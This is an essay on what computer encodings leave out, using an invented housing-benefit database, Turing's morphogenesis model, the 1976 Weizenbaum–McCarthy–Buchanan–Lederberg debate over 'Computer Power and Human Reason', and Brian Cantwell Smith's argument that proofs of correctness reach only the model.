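# Formalization as abstraction: what computer encodings leave out, and when a system can stand in for human judgement

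## What it means to encode part of the world

Formalization means describing part of the world in fixed terms so that a computer can operate on the description. A payroll program works on a description of employees, a weather forecasting program on a description of the atmosphere, and a loan-scoring program on a description of applicants. Every such description leaves out most of what is true of the thing it describes. Computer scientists, philosophers and social researchers draw very different conclusions from this about what a proof that a program is correct can establish, how far people should trust a program's output, and which decisions a machine may make in place of a person.

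An invented example can introduce most of the few terms needed to discuss the dispute. A government office pays a housing benefit and keeps its claimants in a database. Every record has a field named "home address", and the program will not save a record if that field is empty. Three claimants' circumstances do not fit this field. Tom has no home and sleeps in a doorway or, in winter, in a night shelter. Aisha spends three nights a week in her own rented flat and four in her father's house, where she looks after him. Ruth has left a violent partner who is searching for her, and he must not learn her address.

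### From a claimant to a payment

An encoding's target is the part of the world it is meant to describe. In the example, the target is the living arrangements of people who claim the benefit. The office chose this target because of the questions it wanted to answer, chiefly who is entitled, to how much, and where to write to them. An office that wanted to know who was about to lose their home would have had to describe leases and unpaid rent. In 1965 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined a model by the questions it helps someone answer. According to *Philosophy of Modeling* (Podnieks, 2018), his definition was that one object is a model of another, for a given observer, to the extent that the observer can use the first to answer questions that interest him about the second.

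The second element is the model, a simplified conception of the target that supplies the terms for the encoding. The office's model is roughly that each claimant has one home, sleeps there, and safely receives letters sent there. Choosing a model means deciding what to assume about every claimant. Designers often make this choice without writing it down, and the people who drew up this database may never have noticed that they had a model.

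The encoding consists of the data, categories and rules that the computer holds. The office's encoding has one line of text for the address, which the program checks against a list of postal addresses. One rule sets the payment according to the district the address is in, and another counts everyone at the same address as one household. Somebody had to decide that the field would be compulsory and would accept only one address. These decisions look like technical details, so a programmer can easily make them without asking anyone who has met a claimant.

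The program computes an output from the encoding, such as a weekly amount or a printed letter. The designers choose which outputs are possible and what happens to a case that the rules do not cover. Tom's case produces an error message. The last step is action, such as paying money or delivering a letter, and here the office chooses how much authority the output has. A clerk who sees the error message may look for a way round it, or the office may let the program send refusals by itself.

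The psychologist Kenneth Craik described the middle of this sequence in 1943. In Podnieks's summary of his account, a person predicts by translating outside events into words, numbers or other symbols, reasoning from those to further symbols, and translating the result back into events. Machines can do the same. Craik's example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, whose pulleys and levers look nothing like the sea but combine several oscillations into one that closely follows the water level at a given place. Craik's three steps begin after somebody has decided what to translate, and much of what goes wrong for Tom, Aisha and Ruth happens before then.

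### Omission, grouping and substitution

Ruth's record is complete and accurate, but it has no place for the fact that a clerk who reads her address out to a caller claiming to be her husband may get her killed. This is omission, in which the encoding does not record a feature of the target. Omission can also remove whole people. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) recall a data science course in which an assignment required students to delete "anomalous" patients from medical records before fitting a model of insurance risk. The deletion was supposed to improve the model, but Raman and colleagues object that it also made errors more likely for people like those deleted. This example comes from their recollection of a single course, so it does not show how common such deletions are.

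Grouping loses information in a different way from omission. Suppose the office adds a code for "no fixed address". Tom now has a record, and so do a woman who sleeps on her friends' sofas, a man with a hostel bed for the next six months, and a family in a van. The program treats them all alike. Each record now has an entry for where the person lives, but the entry is the same for people whose situations differ in ways that affect what they need. Galison remarks that the set of all animals is more general than the set of red foxes but doesn't seem more abstract, at least as physicists use the word. That is a reason to distinguish grouping from omission, even though "abstraction" commonly covers both.

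The office wants to know where Aisha pays for housing, but it records her postal address as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the fact that matters. For most claimants the two addresses are the same, but Aisha has her letters sent to her father's house because she spends more of the week there. Rents are lower in his district than in hers, so the program pays her the lower rate. The household rule also uses a proxy, since it treats a shared address as a sign of shared costs. If Tom and forty others collect their letters at a day centre and give its address, the program will count forty-one strangers as one household.

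The right repair depends on which loss has occurred. An omission can be repaired by adding a field, a grouping by using finer codes, and a substitution by measuring something else or asking Aisha. Each repair has a drawback. A field marked "confidential address", for example, would protect Ruth from a careless clerk, but a dishonest clerk could use it to find records worth selling.

### Why anyone leaves things out

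Recording everything about a part of the world would not make it easier to understand. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener explained why in *The Role of Models in Science* (1945), which Shalizi, in *Opening a Closed Box*, counts among the first self-conscious accounts of how and why scientists use models. They wrote that no substantial part of the universe is simple enough for people to grasp and control without abstraction, by which they meant replacing it with a model of similar but simpler structure. In a line that Today in Science History reproduces, they wrote that the best material model of a cat is "another, or preferably the same, cat". Such a model leaves nothing out, but it is as hard to understand as the original cat.

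Useful models are selective even when they look like copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a small wooden car in a wind tunnel, which reproduces the real car's shape but not its material. Adding the steel, engine and seats would make the model a more complete copy, but an engineer would learn nothing more about airflow from it.

Rules depend on abstraction as much as models do. A rule that grants a benefit to anyone below a certain income can apply to two people only because it ignores everything else about them. Some of these omissions are right. A benefits record should have no field for the claimant's religion, or for whether the clerk likes her, and it has none. Raman and colleagues sharply criticise abstraction in AI research but do not reject it. They define it as omitting some details and emphasising others to serve a goal, and they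 conclude that every abstraction contains a value judgement about which details matter. They call an abstraction "ungrounded" when it strips away details critical to what it models, and so fails its stated goal or exposes people to harm. By that test, the office should not leave out the danger Ruth is in, though it is right to leave out her religion.

Programmers use "abstraction" in another sense, which is easy to confuse with this one. In *Abstraction in Computer Science*, Colburn and Shute (2007) argue that abstraction aims at information neglect in mathematics and at information hiding in computing. A mathematician who studies right triangles neglects their colour, which plays no further part. A programmer who writes an instruction to save an address does not think about how the machine will store the letters as bytes, the bytes as bits, and the bits as the states of tiny switches. The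 program would fail without those details, but other parts of the system handle them. Messages cross the internet in the same way, through a stack of layers that each rely on the one below without access to how it works.

An engineer can therefore recover detail that a system hides, but not detail that it neglects. Searching every layer of the office's system will turn up every byte of Ruth's address, but nothing about the man who is looking for her. Colburn and Shute drew this contrast to separate two disciplines, though they grant that computer science, like any science, also builds models that drop whatever seems inessential. The benefits database both hides detail and neglects it, and being at ease with hiding may even make neglect harder to notice. Boebert (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, observes that software reverses the usual order of scientific modelling. Scientists describe an object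 that already exists, while programmers write the abstract model first and then build the artefact to match it. Where the artefact is all that matters, a mismatch is a fault in the artefact, and the programmer can fix it. But the benefits database also describes Tom, who existed before it did, and a mismatch with him is a fault in the model.

### Idealization

An idealization describes the target as having features that it is known not to have, such as a frictionless surface. In *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis* (1952), the mathematician Alan Turing set out a theory of how an almost uniform embryo acquires a pattern, and warned readers that his model was "a simplification and an idealization, and consequently a falsification". He left out the electrical properties of cells and their internal structure, which is abstraction. In one version he also treated the cells as geometrical points,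 which is idealization, since he knew that cells have a size. Omission alone need not make a description false, but an idealized description contains at least one false statement, such as the office's assumption that every claimant has exactly one home.

A false assumption may be harmless within limits. Turing's example was a colony of bacteria that grows at a rate proportional to its number, dy/dt = ay, so that y = Ae^(at). The equation assumes unlimited food, which no colony has, but it works well until the colony has grown by a factor of some billions and food runs short.

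The harder problem is to tell in advance which details will matter. In Turing's paper, the small irregularities of a nearly spherical early embryo matter, even though they vary from one embryo to the next and seem to make no difference to the result. If a modeller set them to zero, the embryo would be perfectly symmetrical. Under these chemical laws it would then stay symmetrical for ever, and could never develop into an animal such as a horse, which is not spherically symmetrical.

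Turing used two neighbouring cells to show what the irregularities do. Each cell holds two substances, in concentrations X and Y. Reactions produce the first substance at the rate 5X − 6Y + 1 and the second at the rate 6X − 7Y + 1. Each substance also seeps from the cell that has more of it to the cell that has less, at a rate of 0.5 per unit of difference in concentration for the first and 4.5 for the second. If X and Y equal 1 in both cells, every rate is zero. If instead the first cell has X = 1.06 and Y = 1.02, and the second has X = 0.94 and Y = 0.98, reactions in the first cell add the two substances at rates of 0.18 and 0.22, while seepage removes them at 0.06 and 0.18. The first cell therefore gains the substances at net rates of 0.12 and 0.04, the second loses them at the same rates, and the difference between the cells grows exponentially.

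A modeller can safely ignore the exact form of the irregularities but not their existence. The modeller can't tell this from their size and has to work out what the system does with them. Ruth is one claimant among thousands, so a designer who ranked facts by the number of records they affect would drop hers early.

Turing said only that "it is to be hoped" that his model kept the most important features. Boebert admires the phrase and infers that what a model leaves out is arbitrary. That seems too strong, because Turing had two reasons for leaving out the mechanical forces in the embryo. He presumed that genes act chemically, and including both chemistry and mechanics made the mathematics too hard. The second reason is about the limits of the mathematician rather than about embryos. The model also proved useful despite what it left out. Damerow, in an encyclopedia article on the paper,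 notes that Alfred Gierer and Hans Meinhardt used it in the 1970s to explain how seashell patterns develop.

### Reduction

Reduction means treating what the encoding captures as if it were all there is to the target. Whether this happens depends partly on how people use the encoding. Two offices might have identical databases. In one, a clerk sees that Tom's address field is empty, takes this as a fact about the form, and rings the shelter. In the other, the clerk concludes that a man with no address has no claim. Both databases omit the same things, but only the second office has reduced Tom to his record, so abstraction does not imply reduction.

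The philosopher David Lewis, whom Colburn and Shute cite, held that to abstract from a thing is to ignore some of its features, not to create a new thing that lacks them. Reduction makes this mistake by replacing the claimant with one who consists of fields. Physicists knew of the temptation well before computers. In a nineteenth-century passage quoted in *Abstraction and Science*, William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) and Peter Guthrie Tait complained that a student is too apt to "consider the formula and not the fact as the physical reality".

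Abstraction does not imply reduction, but it can lead to it. A clerk who has only the screen cannot notice what it leaves out, and Raman and colleagues warn that judgements about which details matter can become invisible, and hard to question, once they are part of a working system. Automation brings abstraction closer still to reduction, because a program that stops payments by itself has only the encoding to work from. An office that gives the program the final say therefore treats the encoding as the whole of the matter, whatever its staff believe. The clerk who rings the shelter keeps abstraction from becoming reduction.

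The parties to the dispute agree that every encoding leaves something out, but they disagree about what follows from that. Rosenblueth and Wiener saw no cause for defeatism, since the human mind is finite and partial models are the only means science has developed for understanding the universe. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who became a critic of his own field, feared that formalization reduces what it describes. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued that a proof of correctness applies only to the model, not to the world. Many philosophers of science prefer to judge a model by its purpose, and would want to know what the office means to do with the address before calling the field good or bad. Sanchez Dorado, in *Abstraction as Strategy*, regards abstraction as enormously useful but still asks whether anyone is justified in basing policy on models that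 misrepresent their targets.

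## Weizenbaum's case that formalization reduces what it describes

Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor of computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came to think that his field was teaching people to mistake its models for the things they modelled. He argued this in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, published in *Science* in 1972, and at greater length in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). John McCarthy, who directed Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, attacked the book. The computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, both at Stanford, found more to agree with. Benjamin Kuipers, of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, tried to restate the book's good points more calmly.

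The following is a reconstruction of Weizenbaum's argument, which he did not set out in numbered steps. It draws on the article, a letter in which he defended the book, and passages of the book that he and his reviewers quoted.

1. Every program works on a model, and every model selects some aspects of its target.
2. A program that performs well is a description that works. Performing well does not make it a theory, which would explain the target.
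3. Some programs rest on theories that a user can dispute. Large programs that teams have patched together over many years do not, so nobody can challenge what they produce.
4. A computer gets to know the world in a different way from a person, so its intelligence will be alien to some human affairs.
5. People therefore ought not to give computers certain tasks, even tasks that computers can do.

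The first step is the most heavily reconstructed. In 1972 Weizenbaum put no limit on how complex a computer's model could be, and wrote that only human genius limited its fidelity. He did say that a model and its target share a theory of "some aspects" of their behaviour, which implies that modelling is selective, but he didn't use this point in his argument. The word "therefore" in the last step is also a reconstruction. It hides a moral premise, which Weizenbaum stated separately, that treating someone as less than a whole person dehumanizes him.

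### From a behaving system to the whole man

Selection alone does not establish the conclusion, because people select too. The clerk who rings the shelter about Tom does not know most of what is true of him, and if leaving things out disqualified a program, it would disqualify the clerk as well. Weizenbaum accepted this. He wrote in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) that a surgeon could not cut into living flesh without putting some psychological distance between himself and the patient. He objected to surgeons who keep this up for years and come to see their patients, and eventually everyone including themselves, as nothing more than objects. In the terms of the housing office example, those surgeons have moved from abstraction to reduction.

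Weizenbaum thought computing made this slide easy, partly because a programmer chooses the laws of a simulated world as well as its contents. In *Science and the Compulsive Programmer* (1975), an essay for *Partisan Review*, he pointed out that a programmer can design and simulate an abstract machine whose signals travel faster than light, even though nobody could build it. Later in the essay, he charged that science deliberately distorts reality and then accepts the distortion as a "complete and exhaustive" account.

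Weizenbaum's main example was Herbert Simon, a senior figure in American computer science. Simon had written that an ant, viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple, and that its path looks complicated mainly because the ground is. He said this hypothesis did not depend on whether ants are complex at the level of cells and molecules, as they plainly are. Up to this point Simon had stated what he was leaving out, but he then made the same claim about human beings, and said he believed it held "even for the whole man". Simon may have meant only the whole of a man's behaviour, but Weizenbaum took him to mean the man himself. He objected that nothing Simon knew about computers could support that. Computers do obey the simple general laws of Boolean algebra, and programs are complex because they have to deal with complex surroundings, but neither fact is a reason to think that people are as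 simple as computers. Weizenbaum argued that anyone who starts from Simon's description has already excluded the possibility of an individual with deeply held values, which is why he used the subtitle "How does one insult a machine?"

Weizenbaum wrote that most of the harm computers could do depended much more on the properties people attribute to them than on what anyone can make a computer do. By his account, then, formalization encourages reduction but does not entail it. Whether it does encourage reduction, how often and in whom are empirical questions.

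### A description that works

Weizenbaum's best-known evidence came from his own program, ELIZA (Weizenbaum, 1966), which looked for a keyword in whatever a person typed and used fixed rules to turn the sentence into a reply. One version imitated a psychotherapist. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum explained that he chose the psychiatric interview because it is one of the few kinds of conversation where one party may pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist asks about boats, the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. ELIZA therefore needed no model of boats or of the patient. Yet some people responded to it as if it were a sympathetic companion, which, according to Lederberg (1976), moved Weizenbaum to write the book.

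In another version of his notice, *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Lederberg asked whether those people were confused at all. He suggested that many of them might have found the dialogue useful while knowing well that they were at best talking to themselves. He called the existing answers, including his own, speculative and anecdotal. A much later case supports his caution. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* reports that OpenAI's head of safety described having a "quite emotional, personal conversation" with the voice version of ChatGPT, though she presumably knew what she was talking to. People can be moved by a program without having false beliefs about it, so their emotion is weak evidence that they have reduced human beings to machines.

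ELIZA also illustrates the difference between describing something and understanding it, regardless of how its users felt. Weizenbaum wrote in 1972 that a computer model is "a description that works", and that one can have such a description without understanding the thing described. He was criticizing a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues that answered questions as a paranoid patient might. Weizenbaum denied that the likeness taught anyone anything about paranoia. He said that a plain typewriter mirrors an autistic child, because it gives no response to a typed question, but does nothing to explain autism. (The comparison reflects how people talked about autism in 1972.) Anyone who offers the program as a model of paranoia has to defend a theory of why patients answer as they do, and the program's value as a model depends on whether that theory is right. Writing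 the theory in a programming language may remove its vagueness, but the theory can still be false.

Weizenbaum took his example of a proper theory from the linguists Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle. English turns "John is here" into a question by exchanging two words. Reversing the whole sentence would seem as simple a rule, so a theory of language must explain why people do not ask questions that way. Chomsky and Halle sought the explanation in constraints on the human mind. Weizenbaum compared them to a physicist who writes down the differential equations that every cyclist satisfies. He thought the programmers then trying to make computers understand English were like engineers building a bicycle-riding machine that stays upright by a rule of thumb, such as shifting its weight to the left when it feels a displacement to the left. Such a machine may ride very well, and he granted that engineering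 of this kind often helps theory, as early aircraft design had helped aerodynamics.

The typewriter example shows that a resemblance can be worthless, but the typewriter resembles its target in only one respect. A program that answered thousands of varied questions as patients do would rule out many rival accounts of what is going on in the patients, and that should count as evidence. Lederberg agreed with Weizenbaum that modelling something is not the same as explaining it, but complained that the criticism offered no objective way to recognise true understanding. Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book, "Computer Power and Human Reason"*, doubted that the problem would arise, because he thought it exceedingly unlikely that programmers without a deep theory could produce an intelligent program. Systems that learn from data have since made that view much harder to hold.

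The distinction between describing and explaining settles less about who should make a decision than Weizenbaum's readers might suppose. A housing office can pay Tom the right amount without a theory of homelessness. It needs only a description that works for him and a way for somebody to find out when it has failed.

### Programs without authors

With some programs, it is easy to find out why they failed. Weizenbaum praised two of them in 1972: Dendral, which he said had a better command of chemistry than many chemists with doctorates, and Mathlab, its equivalent in applied mathematics. If a user thinks Mathlab has given a wrong result, then unless the program has a bug, he disagrees with a particular mathematical theory, which he can look up and argue against.

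Weizenbaum wrote that governments and armies relied on a different kind of program, "enormous patchworks" of techniques that programmers had strung together until they worked. He had in mind the Pentagon's war games and the systems that selected bombing targets in Vietnam. A team might take years to build one, and most of the original programmers would have left by the time it came into use. No person or small group could then understand the whole. In his 1975 essay, Weizenbaum described the same fragility on a smaller scale. Whenever a compulsive programmer modifies his program, some other part of it collapses, because the parts interact almost by accident.

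Weizenbaum concluded that people come to act on rules that nobody can state, and that they then cannot change those rules because any substantial alteration would probably stop the system from working. Nobody liked the operating systems of certain large computers, for example, but too many people depended on them for anyone to get rid of them. He cited Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people may be able in principle to work out what a machine is doing, yet do so only long after their criticism could have made a difference.

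Weizenbaum was most concerned that people would lose anyone to argue with. His father used to invoke the ultimate authority by telling him "it is written". The boy could read what was written, imagine a human author, infer that author's values, and eventually agree or disagree. A policy maker who defers to "what the machine says" has no such author to argue with and, Weizenbaum thought, no longer feels responsible for the decision. Aisha could face the same problem at the housing office when she asks why she gets the lower rate. If the clerk can name the district rule, she can object that she pays no rent in that district, but after twenty years of patches the clerk may be able to tell her only the amount.

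In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), McCarthy argued that when someone puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, one should criticise the assumptions rather than rationality. He allowed that the assumptions might be wrong data or, worse, something built into the program. This is a good reply for programs whose assumptions a critic can find, but Weizenbaum was worried about programs where this is impossible.

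Buchanan, whom Weizenbaum's article cites as a co-author of Dendral, took the worry more seriously. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that a program becomes less dangerous if it can show its line of reasoning from problem to solution, and if its users can query its assumptions and methods. He also drew from the book the standard that a competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. Buchanan thus conceded the complaint and turned it into the research problem of how a program can give a manager enough information to accept responsibility for its output.

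Lederberg, by contrast, thought some problems were too complex for programs that people write out in detail. Programmers would have to let programs grow, he argued, and nobody should trust the result merely because its designers were clever. Each such program would be an experiment, "to be validated only by experience". An office can use this kind of testing to measure how often its payments are wrong, but Aisha can't use it to find out what is wrong with hers. Testing therefore addresses the fear of error better than the problem that people no longer have anything to dispute.

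Ten years later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986), McCarthy was still unworried. He wrote that he had not yet heard of anyone trusting an expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules) too much, and that if anyone did, events would rudely correct the mistake. Weizenbaum had already given a reason to doubt that correction in 1972. An institution that cannot do without a system or safely alter it may keep the system even after discovering the mistake.

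This is the best-supported part of Weizenbaum's case, but it is not really about formalization. Mathlab is at least as formal as a war game, so formality cannot be why the war game is beyond challenge. The causes are size, haste and staff turnover, which also affect institutions that run on paper. People can also give up responsibility without a computer. As Buchanan noted, Weizenbaum's book describes physicians who have become "mere conduits between their patients and the major drug manufacturers".

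### An intelligence with a different upbringing

Weizenbaum would have objected to some uses of computers even if every program could explain itself as well as Mathlab. McCarthy read Weizenbaum's book as claiming that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum replied by quoting a passage from it in which he saw "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He argued that this intelligence would always be alien to human intelligence "with respect to a certain range of human affairs", because people acquire their knowledge of the world by growing up among other people, and a computer's acquaintance with the world must be different.

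Lederberg thought that most of Weizenbaum's arguments about the limits of machines merely repeated a personal faith, but he found this one persuasive. He wrote that the knowledge behind compassion and judgement needs the lifelong experience of having been human, or "in a word, of having shared love". Kuipers reached a similar view from social science. He argued that an enormous cultural gulf would separate an intelligent computer from people, and that social scientists can say a good deal about how much culture a psychiatrist needs to share with a patient, or a judge with those who come before him. He therefore thought a computer unsuitable for either job, but he called this a technical judgement and not a moral one, so evidence could overturn it.

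McCarthy offered a counter-example. People who are deaf and blind from early life lack much of the experience that others have, yet those who overcome their handicaps develop a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. But these people have human bodies and grew up among people who looked after them, so the example shows that a mind can do without some of the usual channels of experience, not that it can do without a human upbringing. Still, it is fair to ask Weizenbaum which experiences are indispensable, and for which affairs. In his letter he left the "certain range" unspecified.

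In 1986 McCarthy made a different and, on the whole, stronger reply. He suggested that a program might learn by scientific experiment how people work and come to know more about them than they know about themselves, much as people know more about dogs and apes than those animals do. He admitted that this was only an opinion, and compared the dispute to an argument about whether humanity will ever travel to other galaxies. If he was right, an alien intelligence could know a great deal about people. Someone who wants to resist his argument must hold that accurate knowledge from outside is not enough for a judge or a therapist, who needs to know a human life from within.

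Anyone who holds this view must also apply it to people. A judge may have grown up in very different circumstances from the defendant's, and a benefits officer may never have been homeless. Kuipers's gulf is a matter of degree, and it is wider between some people than others. Lederberg accepted this implication, writing that people should trust their human moral leaders on the same grounds, and only when those leaders satisfy them.

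### From "alien" to "ought not"

Buchanan summarized the book in three propositions: it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons; computers can never fully understand human problems; and it is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy with them. He supported the second by arguing that computers must ignore whatever a language cannot describe. Buchanan thus emphasized the selectivity of programs, whereas Weizenbaum, in his letter, stressed their upbringing.

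Buchanan found the first proposition the hardest to apply. He observed that people sometimes want others to treat them as anonymous, for example when they vote. A counting clerk who considered each voter as a whole person would be corrupting the election. Similarly, the benefits record with no field for religion protects Ruth by ignoring something that may matter a great deal to her. Weizenbaum's remarks about surgeons, which he wrote to McCarthy on another point, suggest how he might have answered. He held that a surgeon's partial view of a patient is acceptable, even necessary, as long as the surgeon does not lose his perception of the patient as a whole. By that test, the housing office could let a program calculate Tom's payment only if someone there still knew him as more than a record. Weizenbaum did not draw this conclusion, which is milder than his own.

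Weizenbaum wanted some uses of computers ruled out altogether. His main example was psychotherapy by machine, which he opposed even if it should "cure" people, because he feared that it would lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects. He compared it to prefrontal lobotomy, which also "cured" certain disorders but did serious harm. McCarthy replied that an operation which destroys essential parts of the personality does not cure anyone. Both men objected to the damage to the patient, though McCarthy took it to mean that the cure had failed, while Weizenbaum saw it as a harm that came with the cure. Their main disagreement was over harm to human culture at large, which no trial on individual patients would measure.

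The conclusion therefore rests on two independent arguments. The first is that there is nobody to argue with. This justifies keeping a decision away from a system that nobody can question, whatever its intelligence is like, but it no longer applies if Buchanan's kind of program can be built and managers use it as he hoped. The second combines the claim that the computer's intelligence is alien with the moral claim about whole persons. Improving a program's explanations would not remove this objection, so it could support a permanent ban. But Weizenbaum defended this argument less well. He did not specify which affairs a computer must remain alien to, or show that an alien intelligence wrongs the person it serves even when it does the task well.

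### Who answered whom

The reviewers carried on most of the quarrel over the computer network that joined their laboratories. McCarthy had circulated a draft review by March 1976. Kuipers wrote to him on 19 March, praised the draft as "very well done and to the point", and enclosed his own seven points about what was good in the book. One of them, which Weizenbaum could hardly have put better, was that until someone knows what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility, it must be emphatically clear that a human being is responsible for anything a machine does.

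Weizenbaum answered McCarthy on 16 April, in some anger. McCarthy had linked the book to the politics of the new left and to struggles over appointments at MIT, and Weizenbaum called such tactics indecent. He then addressed the five "main points" that McCarthy had attributed to him. He accepted only one as it stood, that people should not program computers to do certain tasks. He said the book's actual main point, so far as it had one, was that no single way of seeing the world is enough to understand it, whether that is the computer metaphor, science, religion or political dogma. He explained that science impoverishes people's view of life only when they take it to be the sole legitimate perspective. This is the most general form of his charge against Simon, and it is not an objection to building models.

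Two days later McCarthy agreed to drop the phrase about the new left unless he could put the point more clearly. He also admitted that he had misstated the place of science among the sources of knowledge, after Weizenbaum asked him whether science was how he knew that his children were his own. He now called science the main reliable source of general knowledge, including knowledge of human behaviour, but he was not satisfied with this formulation either. The admission concedes little to Weizenbaum's main point, because knowing who one's children are is ordinary factual knowledge. It is compatible with science and hardly amounts to the other way of seeing the world that his point requires.

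McCarthy also complained that the book kept pairing its assertions with counter-assertions. Sarasin (2022), rereading the German edition more than forty years after it appeared, also finds the argument sweeping and contradictory, and its cultural criticism backward-looking. Weizenbaum was at least consistent about machine intelligence, since a mind can be intelligent without limit and still be foreign to some human concerns. He and McCarthy continued to disagree about science. According to *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, Weizenbaum held that scientific knowledge is never produced by reason alone, because whether a counter-example is accepted also depends on who offers it, from which school, and in which journal. In 1986, McCarthy objected that a similar remark gave scientific opinion more power than it has or even claims, since researchers can find support from many sources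 and academic freedom protects those who dissent.

McCarthy ended his reply of April 1976 with a challenge to a public debate at MIT and a list of questions that he thought Weizenbaum had passed over. He asked what made research "obscene", as Weizenbaum had called some of it, and how a poor graduate student could be sure of avoiding it. He also asked whether support for artificial intelligence should continue, and why Chomsky's research was acceptable when Weizenbaum's book compared work like that of Terry Winograd and Roger Schank, who wrote programs to understand English, to a drunkard's search. McCarthy was asking for a criterion, which Weizenbaum had not given in the letter that prompted this reply.

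Weizenbaum was on better terms with Lederberg and Buchanan. Lederberg (1976) mentioned that he had changed one sentence, possibly the one on moral responsibility, after Weizenbaum pointed out an unintended reading. In March Lederberg had written that those who deify machines deserve the human sacrifices that may follow. The other version warns against "lazy delegation to machines", which is close to Weizenbaum's own view. In September Weizenbaum (1976) told Buchanan that his answer to McCarthy should stand, because McCarthy seemed unwilling to revise, but that his answer to Lederberg no longer applied. He found Buchanan's own review "sufficiently deep" to need a considered reply, which he would not find the time to write. Stanford issued the three reviews together that November, according to the Computer History Museum's catalogue entry for the *Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory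 technical reports*.

The most searching objections went unanswered in that exchange. Weizenbaum had urged scientists to renounce projects with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects, and Buchanan replied that this would rule out almost any interesting research on energy, transport or communication. Weizenbaum had also said that others need not adopt his criteria, but should have the courage to refuse when an inner voice told them an act was wrong. Buchanan pointed out that nobody knows what another person's conscience tells him, so it is little comfort to hear that he has consulted it. Weizenbaum asked of the duty to exempt life from being treated as an object, "Why does it have to be explained?" Buchanan answered that the public and its legislators cannot make informed decisions about research if scientists give no reasons for stopping it. This last objection draws on the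 strongest part of Weizenbaum's own case. He had condemned the Pentagon's systems because they gave people nothing to agree or disagree with, and a scientist who refuses without explanation leaves them in the same position.

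## The argument that a proof of correctness stops at the model

Weizenbaum feared programs whose rules nobody could state or dispute. Program verification looks like a remedy. Its practitioners write a specification, which is a formal statement of what a program must do, and then prove mathematically that the program does it. According to McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, Alan Turing proved a small program correct in 1948. By the 1980s the US Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on the technique. Brian Cantwell Smith, of Xerox's Palo Alto research centre and Stanford, wrote *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) for a congress of physicians campaigning against nuclear war. He argued that verification could not make computer-controlled nuclear weapons safe, for a reason that applies to any program that acts on the world.

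### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar had picked up its own signals reflected from the rising moon. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report because the system was new, international tension was not especially high, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. They did not order a counter-attack. Smith took the story from a 1972 book that relied on newspaper reports, so the details are not first-hand, but his argument depends only on the outline.

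Smith's argument starts from the fact that models are selective. The designer of a system that gives drugs to patients might treat the absorption rate as proportional to body weight, and would ignore the patients' taste in music. Smith did not object to this, but he pointed out that an action affects the whole of a thing, including everything the model left out. A doctor, for example, injects a drug into the whole patient. Smith once saw a tractor get into trouble at a junction because the lights, whose designers had not included such slow vehicles in their model, changed when it was only halfway across.

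Smith drew a diagram with the computer on the left, the model in the middle and the world on the right. Logicians use model theory to describe precisely how descriptions and programs correspond to a model. Smith said that nobody had a theory of how the model corresponds to the world, and that researchers hardly agreed on what one would look like.

A proof of correctness covers only the left-hand side of this diagram. It relates a program to a specification, and the designers write both in terms of the model. If they forgot the moon, it is missing from both, and the proof can still succeed. Smith therefore saw no reason to think a proof would have revealed the problem at Thule. He considered calling such a result correctness "somewhere between misleading and immoral" and proposed "relative consistency" instead.

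That name understates what verification proves. Two descriptions are consistent if both could be true together. By Smith's own definition, a proof of correctness establishes that any system which obeys the program will satisfy the specification. This is implication, which is stronger than consistency. But it is still a relation between two formal texts, which is all his argument requires.

### The factors of fourteen

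Smith's example of a faulty specification shows that a program proved correct can still fail to do what its programmer wants, even when the task involves only numbers. A programmer wants to split a number into factors. She writes the specification "given a number C, produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C", and proves that her program meets it. She enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The program always returns 1 and the number itself, which satisfies the specification. She adds the conditions A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1 and changes the program to match. It may now return −1 and −14, whose product is also 14.

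Smith stopped there, but the amended specification also permits ½ and 28 for 14, because it does not require whole numbers. If the programmer requires whole numbers greater than 1, she rules out every wrong answer for 14. But then no program can meet the specification for 13, which has no such factors, so she still has to decide what should happen to primes.

The specification fails to express what its author wanted. The task is pure arithmetic, so the fault is not a mismatch between a model and the world, and Smith kept it separate from the problem at Thule. The factoring fault is also easier to find, since a single trial with the number 14 exposes it. A trial of the warning system would have exposed the problem with the moon only if somebody had thought to include the moon or had run the system under a real sky. Smith made this point about simulated wars, which rest on the same kind of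 model as the software they are supposed to test.

He still saw value in verification, because writing a complete specification forces people to make their model explicit, and he thought they often found mistakes while doing so. But he regarded a proof as "at best added insurance" on top of experience with the system in its actual setting, which he hoped nobody would ever gain with a missile defence system.

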